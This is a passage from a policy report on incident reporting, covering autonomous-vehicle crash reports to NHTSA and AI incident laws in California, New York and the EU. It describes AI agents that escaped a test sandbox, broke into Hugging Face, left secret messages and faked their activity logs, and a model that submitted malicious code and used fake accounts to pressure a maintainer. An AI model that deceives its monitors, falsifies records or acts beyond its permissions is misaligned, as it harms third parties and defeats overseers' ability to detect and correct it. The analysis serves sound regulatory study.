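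Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential information to anyone outside the agency, including state governments, and that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

That is a fair account of the law, but NHTSA itself chose which fields companies may claim as confidential. Waymo, Zoox and other driverless operators have published detailed narratives, apparently without revealing anything they needed to protect. NHTSA could require a short public account of every crash and let companies put technical details in a separate confidential field. Companies would then have to disclose basic facts, such as that a car crossed the median, and justify withholding details such as a software parameter.

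### Reports in the wrong category

NHTSA requires companies to report more kinds of crashes for ADS than for Level 2 systems, so a company that labels a driverless prototype as Level 2 can avoid reporting tow-aways and minor damage.

According to NHTSA, companies have misfiled ADS reports as Level 2 and Level 2 reports as ADS. The agency is working with them to correct the data, but it has not published how many reports were wrong. Errors in both directions suggest confusion more than deliberate misfiling, because a company that labels a Level 2 car as an ADS takes on extra paperwork with no benefit. A particular company could still be misfiling deliberately, but outsiders cannot check without figures for each company.

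The ADS and Level 2 categories are easy to confuse. Suppose a company is testing software that it hopes will one day drive without a human, while an employee sits at the wheel and watches the road. This looks like a Level 2 system in use, but under the order it is an ADS, because a prototype takes the category of the system it is meant to become. The label therefore depends partly on what the company intends, which NHTSA cannot determine from a car's log.

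An accurate report can also be overlooked. A company that cannot tell which type of system was engaged may enter "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA leaves these reports out of its public charts and publishes them in a third data file, labelled "Other", so a researcher who downloads only the ADS and Level 2 files will miss them. If the company has also redacted its narrative, people outside the agency cannot read the explanation the entry refers them to.

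### When silence pays

Ethics aside, a company gains by not reporting an incident if the expected cost of reporting is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The General Order's figures allow a rough version of this calculation.

The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day, so a report that is 60 days late risks up to $1,672,440. If NHTSA caught 5% of late reports, a hypothetical rate, the average penalty for a report that late would be at most about $83,600.

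A report costs about $253 in staff time. Skipping it to save that amount would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were below about one in 6,600, so a sensible company wouldn't do so just to avoid the paperwork.

The costs that might tempt a company to withhold a report come after filing. If a report has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $50 million recall that would not otherwise happen, its expected cost is $100,000, and not filing becomes cheaper. Most reports describe ordinary collisions and carry almost no such risk. A cynical company would file those promptly and withhold the few that point to a defect, so NHTSA would receive thousands of reports from it but not the ones it most needed.

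The real penalty could be smaller than this estimate because NHTSA can settle for less than the maximum, and usually only the company and the agency know how close a settlement came to it. The penalty could also be larger. Cruise also faced prosecutors and lost its California permit, and the employees it identified as responsible no longer work there. Managers unconcerned by an $83,600 average may still care a great deal about keeping their jobs.

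Some crashes are also much easier to detect than others. Police, firefighters and a badly injured victim were at the scene of the Cruise crash, so there was little chance of hiding it for long, but a car that clips a pole in an empty car park at night may go undetected. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 10% increases the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine, and NHTSA can do it without new legislation.

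The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $139,356,994, the equivalent of about 5,000 days of lateness. One hundred reports that are each 50 days late would reach it. Further delay in the same series adds nothing to the penalty, so the deterrent is weakest for a company whose whole reporting system has broken down.

Daily penalties also give a company a strong reason to hide a missed report, unless it trusts NHTSA to be lenient. Suppose a company discovers a crash that it should have reported 300 days ago. If it reports the crash now, it faces a penalty of up to $8.4 million. If it says nothing for another 60 days and the chance of detection is still 5%, the expected penalty is about $500,000.

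Cruise's settlement shows what leniency might look like. The company corrected four old reports without a separate penalty for each, but it got those terms only after NHTSA had caught it. The agency could promise in advance to waive or sharply reduce the penalty when a company corrects its own report before anyone asks.

All of this assumes that someone weighs the incentives, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were fixated on news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They were proud of having the video that disproved this, and gave far less attention to the end of it, which showed the dragging. A larger fine might have made senior lawyers read the report more carefully, but it would have done little to help a paralegal whom nobody had told about the dragging.

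### Immunity for people who report

American aviation takes nearly the opposite approach to mistakes that may be known only to the people who made them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report safety problems in confidence, including their own errors. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identifying details before adding a report to its database. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement. The program does not cover accidents or crimes.

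If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, such as radar records, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Such a pilot has almost nothing to lose by reporting and gives up the protection by staying silent.

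Under a scheme like this, a safety driver or engineer could write to a neutral body in confidence, without a manager's approval. This could bring in reports of near-misses, confusing displays and bad handoffs, which NHTSA has declined to make compulsory. It might also have helped at Cruise, where the employee who had set up the company's system for reporting to NHTSA thought the report should have mentioned the dragging, but was on holiday when it was filed.

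A voluntary reporting system that removes identifying details could not replace compulsory crash reports. People choose whether to file, so a rise in reports may mean more errors or just more willingness to admit them. Without the identifying details, a regulator may struggle to tell whose product needs a recall. Even aviation still requires operators to notify investigators of accidents.

Immunity also suits an individual who has made an honest mistake much better than a company with a defective product. If carmakers could escape a penalty for a defect by reporting it, they would have less reason to fix it. Any immunity for companies should therefore cover only late or incomplete reporting, and carmakers should still have to recall unsafe cars.

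### Checking reports after the event

When NHTSA renewed the order's paperwork approval in 2026, some commenters, including Marsh's company, Robo Shepherd, asked for independent or additional verification of what companies report. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would cause delay and burden companies. It also said that some proposals, such as real-time third-party checks and tamper-proof digital ledgers, would amount to vehicle design standards, which do not belong in a reporting rule. It added that the reports are only one of its sources, since it investigates some incidents itself.

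Delay is a good reason not to check reports before companies file them, but later checks would not hold up filing. NHTSA could randomly select 2% of first reports, about 180 a year, request each vehicle's log and video, and compare them with the report's narrative and category. If each check took a full day, one analyst could do them all in less than a year. Companies would have to find the records, but driverless taxi operators should have them readily available.

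Even a 2% chance of a random check would matter for omissions, because they can go uncorrected for a long time. The maximum penalty for a report left incomplete for a year would be about $10.2 million, so a 2% chance of incurring it would mean an expected penalty of roughly $200,000 from the random check alone. NHTSA could also check severe crashes more often than bumper scrapes. These checks would miss crashes that companies never reported, because the sample would come from the reports.

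NHTSA is right that it does not depend entirely on companies' own accounts. It had the Cruise video within a day, but Cruise had volunteered it when the crash was already in the news. Cruise's own review revealed the gaps in the four other reports.

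## Triggers for general-purpose AI models

Investigators could prove what Cruise had left out because the collision had a time, a place and a victim. Developers of general-purpose AI models often have no such event to report. These models can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating a web browser, and other companies build products on them.

Suppose a start-up builds a debt-advice app on a developer's model. In March the app gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and in May she loses her flat. The start-up knows who she is, but only the developer, which has never heard of her, can examine the model. The harm had no single moment of impact and came two months after the model's wrong answer.

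A time window would be little help because so many people use the same model. If a tenth of a country's adults had used it in the previous 30 days, a 30-day window would link it to roughly a tenth of all evictions, car crashes and frauds that adults suffer, nearly all by coincidence. A causal trigger would produce far fewer reports, but the developer would have to judge events inside other companies' products, which it rarely hears about.

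State lawmakers have listed a few kinds of reportable event, most of which count only if they involve death, injury or disaster. This requirement is hardest to justify for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that breaks into a server usually leaves records of the time and target, so its developer could report the break-in almost as easily as a carmaker reports a crash.

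### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
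2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

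These definitions exclude some serious incidents, whereas NHTSA's order covers even a crash that grazes a cyclist's elbow. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, the developer has nothing to report until someone is hurt, although nobody can take back the copy and the thieves could misuse the model for years. Or a model might give a terrorist expert-level help with a chemical weapon, leading to an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 25. On the natural reading, the developer does not have to report the attack, because nobody stole the weights, the developer had not lost control of a model that did what its user asked, and the 45 victims fall below the catastrophic threshold. However, a court might decide that a catastrophic risk can "materialize" with fewer victims than the definition mentions.

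The fourth kind is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It depends on the developer judging that its model has become more dangerous, a conclusion few developers will want to reach. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company does not otherwise have to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The codified text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend its report, whereas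 NHTSA requires carmakers to update theirs. A developer could therefore comply by filing one paragraph and never updating it.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also report regardless of whether an incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might mention a dangerous episode that SB 53 does not make reportable, but only if the company's assessment did.

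### New York's earlier clock

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the legislature rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same harm levels as California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

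The important difference between New York's and California's rules is when the deadline starts. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did. California gives developers 15 days from discovery, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets to mean that the incident must definitely have happened.

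Suppose an engineer finds records on a Monday suggesting that an agent disabled a safety system and injured a factory worker, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to confirm it. In California, the company could argue that its 15 days begin when the lawyers finish. In New York, it would probably have to report by Thursday. New York's reasonable-belief standard closes much of the loophole in rules that wait for a company to "become aware" of an incident. Events outside the four definitions still don't have to be reported, even if the company reasonably believes they happened.

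New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. NHTSA could fine a carmaker about $1 million for a report that is 36 days late, but New York's maximum does not rise with each day of delay, though the fine depends partly on the severity of the violation. New York's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

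Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the comparison of the three states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Europe's deadlines

The EU AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Article 55 requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but does not give a number of days. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets the deadlines.

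| Serious incident involving | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period for the initial report starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so it is not late merely because harm in someone else's product took time to come to light. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

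Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents. They check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and they give users and the companies that build on their models a way to report problems. Carmakers have no such duty under NHTSA's order, although Consumer Reports has asked for one.

The cybersecurity deadline makes the code broader than California's law, which would not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. But the code does not fit well with the act, whose definition of a serious incident lists four kinds of harm and does not include security breaches. The same definition applies to high-risk systems under Article 73. A provider could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of these harms, such as serious harm to property or an infringement of people's rights. The Commission could settle this by stating that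 a serious breach is enough to require a report.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Providers that don't sign still have the duty in Article 55, but without fixed deadlines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers have reported so far

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported under these laws. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's is due a year later. The EU also treats information from providers as confidential.

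California's SB 53 may well cover no companies. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The hearing concerned an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out that summer. During a test of their hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

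KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law did not cover the incident because nobody died or was injured, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound for three of the law's four kinds of incident, since there was no catastrophic harm either. The second is doubtful. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking.

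There is some evidence that the models did deceive OpenAI. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit research group, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to get past OpenAI's monitoring, the only remaining condition is that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company seems a reasonable example of that. However, stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the law does not explain how to connect the two. Snow spoke before METR and another group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, but the office's later statement did not change his conclusion.

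SB 53 also did not cover several similar events that Mission Local describes. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists Google among the companies with recent incidents.

California has pursued OpenAI without an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for more details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta could act because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the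 attack public, which SB 53 did not require.

### A test in the United Kingdom

The wording is harder to apply to a second event, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found no harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and run it with its cyber safeguards off. It published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

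Under SB 53, the first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out. Nobody tampered with the model's weights. A cyberattack without human oversight is one type of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but no catastrophic harm followed. The model arguably escaped its operators' control, since they had not wanted it to attack a stranger's project, but nobody was hurt. That leaves the fourth kind, which has five conditions.

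| Condition | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Yes | Yes |
| It used them against its developer | Probably, if it faked the logs to mislead OpenAI | No, against the project's maintainer |
| It meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable | No sign of it |
| It was not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably met | Probably met |
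| The episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Arguable |

The UK test did not meet the second or third condition, so Anthropic did not have to report it. The model lied to a stranger outside the company. The case for a report would have been much stronger if it had told the same lies to Anthropic's own monitoring staff, although lying to a stranger is at least as worrying for the public.

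Lawmakers had a good reason for the exclusion in the fourth condition, since a developer that deliberately tempts its model to lie should not have to report each lie. But the exclusion assumes that a model's behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rates are harder to interpret.

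Even if New York's law had been in force in July, the result would have been the same as under California's, because New York's 72-hour reporting period would never have started.

Europe's law probably would not require a report either. An incident is serious under the act only if it leads to one of the four harms, and the institute found none. The code's five-day deadline applies to cybersecurity breaches, not failed attacks. That would change if the project had accepted the code and someone had used the opening to steal data, but the regulator would then learn of the attack only after it was complete.

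The institute, which saw the conduct first, has no reporting duty under any of these laws. California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but the event must still meet the definition, and the state does not have to review their reports. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting, which matters more for a small testing firm than for a government institute.

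New York's first version of the RAISE Act would have come closest to covering the UK test. As the New York State Senate published it, the bill covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not any harm had followed. These included a frontier model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorised use of the model. Anthropic could still have disputed whether the UK test demonstrated an increased risk, but the absence of an injury and the identity of the person deceived would not have mattered. The legislature repealed this version before it took effect.

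### Federal bills and the White House Accord

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how the government would find out what is happening inside a company:

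- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

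Approval before release would not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and one of them was unreleased. An on-site evaluator might have caught it, and would not have needed OpenAI to decide whether the event met a definition. The liability rule would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to prevent the attack, but also a stronger reason to keep quiet about an attack that the victim had not noticed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

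None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so developers could face federal and state deadlines for the same event. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already address this overlap by letting the state designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so that a developer who follows the federal rule also complies with the state one. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each report. California's law has no such requirement, so the state's emergency office might have to ask federal officials about an incident in California.

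Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a company finds and records its incidents, which would help with omissions like Cruise's. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no statutory fine, and an auditor the company hired is in a weaker position than a regulator.

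### Proposals for a better trigger

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has done the most to standardise the vocabulary. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report might contain, seven of them mandatory. If countries used the same items, their regulators could compare cases and notice when the same failure occurred in more than one country.

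The framework is much less useful for deciding when a developer must report. Almost any capable model could "plausibly" lead to harm, so a law that required developers to report every hazard would leave them guessing which ones the regulator wanted.

*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a proposal aimed more directly at lawmakers. It lists what every mandatory report should include, such as the type of incident, the severity of the harm and technical details of the system, and it counts near misses as incidents. CSET had earlier recommended combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This combination suits general-purpose models because the person who sees the harm often works for neither the developer nor the company that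 built the product.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim drew on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. They treat the trigger as one of seven design choices. The others include who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. Their framework separates the type of event from how far the risk has materialised, while SB 53 combines the two. Separating them would let a legislator keep California's list of dangerous events but delete the requirement that someone be hurt.

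In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, after lobbying against the law the year before. Its proposed wording would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who suspects that the request would also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the monitoring. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and the wording is still worth judging on its merits.

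The table applies these definitions to five events, the last three of which are invented. OpenAI's wording includes a monitoring duty but would need an explicit reporting duty added.

| Event | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test break into another company's servers | No, according to California | Probably | Yes |
| A model in a test submits malicious code to a real project; no harm follows | No | Probably | Only if the code could have got past security controls and exposed confidential information |
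| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No | Probably | No |
| A model gives expert help with an attack that kills 20 and seriously injures 25 | Probably not | Probably | No |
| A model in a sealed test tries to escape and fails | No | Arguable | No |

OpenAI's wording covers little beyond the incident that prompted it, a common fault in rules written after a scandal. It would work well as a fifth kind of critical safety incident but badly as a replacement for the existing four.

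California may change its threshold. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The current threshold is producing very little of that evidence, and the summer's best-known incident did not meet it.

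### The dispute over near misses

Most of these disagreements are about whether companies should report events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NHTSA declined to collect near misses for cars. Its reasons are weaker for frontier AI, because the agency can learn from thousands of reportable crashes on American roads each year, whereas regulators would want to learn about AI disasters before they happen. If an AI disaster killing more than 50 people happened once in 20 years, a rule covering only such disasters would produce one report in that time.

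The attack on Hugging Face shows what earlier reports might have achieved. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack became public. If OpenAI had been required to report that activity, the state could have asked in June what the company was doing about it. The state might not have asked, and OpenAI might have given a reassuring answer. But outside investigators did not examine this later either. METR and Redwood Research had access to only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to assess its safeguards or its response.

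Near misses may be useful only if they share causes with the disasters they are supposed to predict. In aviation they often do, since misreading the same instrument can cause a scare on one flight and a crash on another. The link is less clear between a model hacking a server to cheat on a test and the risk that a terrorist could use that model to make a weapon. It is more direct for loss of control, because an agent that escapes its test environment has already taken the first step that a more dangerous agent would take.

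Near misses are also hard to define. A crash either happened or did not, but an agent that tries a locked door, finds it locked and moves on might be attempting a break-in or just looking for a file. Aviation deals with this by listing particular incidents that operators must notify even when nobody is hurt, such as certain engine failures. An AI regulator could do the same, and a first list might contain four items:

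- someone outside the developer obtains a copy of a frontier model's weights;
- an agent gets past an access control on a system that nobody authorised it to enter;
- an agent acts on a real person or organisation outside its test environment in a way its operators had not allowed, and hides its identity or purpose;
- a model disables its developer's monitoring or falsifies its records, unless the developer had set up the test to see whether it would.

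This list would include both the attack on Hugging Face and the UK test, but not the failed escape from a sealed test. It treats a model's actions inside the test environment as test results and its actions against outsiders as incidents. This also gives developers less reason to cut back on testing. If every bad test result led to a report, developers could reduce their reports by testing less, much as companies could improve their disengagement figures in California by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Under this list, a better way to reduce reports would be to build a more secure test environment.

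The remaining objection is the cost of reviewing alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and ten involve a real attempt to break into something. An automated monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. The developer's staff would have to read about 1,009 alerts a day to find the nine real attempts. At ten minutes each, that is 168 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time reviewers, and more to cover weekends.

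A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford that, and one that runs a million agents a day should arguably be reading the alerts anyway. A smaller developer would find the expense harder to meet, though it would also have fewer sessions to check. The monitor matters more than the reviewers, since halving the false alarms would nearly halve the work. OpenAI says its new safeguards for testing and training models have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but those safeguards include stronger security as well as monitoring, and the company would presumably want many of them even without a reporting law.

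The regulator's share of the work would be smaller. Nine genuine attempts a day is about 3,300 a year, roughly a third of the number of reports NHTSA expects about cars, and most would fail at the first access control and never reach the list. California's Office of Emergency Services would need staff who can read server logs, and it could start with the few cases in which an agent gained access.

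## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

California will publish its first summary of developers' incident reports in January 2027. If it lists none, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had no critical safety incidents or had some and didn't report them. Every mandatory scheme has this problem, because the regulator's files contain only what companies send and nobody has a complete list to compare them with. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many incidents are missing.

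### Looking for incidents in other records

Electrek started from Tesla's redacted reports and matched them to news stories. It could find deaths whose news coverage had missed the automation, but not crashes that Tesla had never reported. To find unreported crashes, a researcher has to start from some other record and look for each incident in the regulator's files.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, estimated how many medical device problems went unreported. Chelimsky (1987), in *Medical Devices*, described the results to a House subcommittee. GAO asked staff at a national sample of hospitals about problems they had met in 1984 with ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps and replacement heart valves. If staff had reported a problem to an outside organisation, the auditors went there and asked what had happened to the report, following it until it reached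 the FDA or went no further.

GAO estimated from its sample that 1,175 problems had occurred. Staff had told someone outside the hospital about 51% of them. The manufacturers' central files contained 12%, and the FDA's files less than 1%.

Messages got lost for ordinary reasons. Hospitals passed on 83% of their messages by word of mouth, and more than half of those meant for manufacturers went only to a regional office. Over half of the staff didn't know they could contact the FDA directly. Staff were less likely to tell anyone outside the hospital about a problem if it had injured a patient, and one of the problems they didn't report outside involved a death.

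The 1% figure is out of date because the FDA's rule requiring manufacturers to report took effect only in mid-December 1984. GAO also chose devices that experts considered troublesome and asked each hospital for one significant problem, so 1,175 is not a national total. Underreporting within hospitals is still relevant, because manufacturers cannot report problems that nobody tells them about.

A later study compared the FDA's database with press and court archives. Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues found 245 injuries and deaths in the database involving the da Vinci surgical robot between January 2000 and August 2012, including 71 deaths, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, eight cases were not properly reported to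 the FDA, including five that were never reported and two that were reported only after a press story.

Eight is a minimum, because a case could enter the comparison only if someone had sued or a journalist had written about it, and most injured patients neither sue nor appear in the news. The count of known injuries also depends on how researchers search the database. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review of the legal risks, cites another analysis of the same database that counted 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries up to the end of 2013. The extra 16 months, when reports were rising fast, explain some of the difference, but different search methods probably explain some too.

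The FDA has also looked for missing reports by inspecting hospitals. It began in December 2015, after contaminated medical scopes had infected patients and a surgical cutting tool had spread undetected cancers, and it faulted 12 hospitals (KFF Health News, *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*). Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the events looked like ones the hospitals had to report, but the agency had found no matching reports (The Cancer Letter, *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*). Because the inspections followed public scandals, they cannot give a national rate either.

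*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, while 17% had ever reported one. If the two groups are comparable, at most four in ten of those who had seen such an event had reported any. Results differed widely between surveys, so this figure is approximate.

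No published study seems to have matched General Order reports to state crash files. NHTSA does some checking against police reports, but it doesn't state in its notice how many missing crashes it has found. Outsiders would struggle to do the matching because NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number from its public files. Those details would best identify a crash in police records.

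NHTSA has the full details of reported crashes and could fairly easily estimate how many crashes involving driverless fleets go unreported. It could ask each operator for a list of its vehicles, find every police report that mentions one, and check whether the operator reported the crash.

Unreported crashes are harder to estimate for Level 2 cars because police records seldom show whether the system was on. NHTSA could take a random sample of serious police-reported crashes involving these cars and ask the manufacturers for the logs. If, for example, the logs showed that the system had been engaged within the window in 40 of 1,000 crashes, and manufacturers had reported 24 of those 40, the capture rate would be 60%. At that rate, the 3,704 Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects each year would imply about 6,200 reportable crashes. The estimate would still leave out crashes that the police never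 recorded and those involving cars that keep no usable log.

### Estimating from two incomplete lists

Matching finds only the incidents that appear on at least one list. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Biologists use it to count animals, for example by marking and releasing some fish and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

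If one source contains a events, another contains b, and m events appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = (a × b) / m

Suppose a company has reported 80 injuries to a regulator, hospital records contain 50, and 20 are in both. The company reported 20 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all injuries, the total is 200 (80 ÷ 0.4). The two sources together contain 110 different injuries (80 + 50 − 20), so an estimated 90 appear in neither.

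The formula assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually false for incidents, because a severe injury is more likely than a minor one to lead to an ambulance, a lawyer and a call to the manufacturer. In the next example, the true total is again 200 and the lists are the same length as before, but both sources record severe injuries much more often than minor ones.

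| | Severe | Minor | All injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| In the company's reports | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| In the hospital records | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| In both | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 40 | 160 | 133 |

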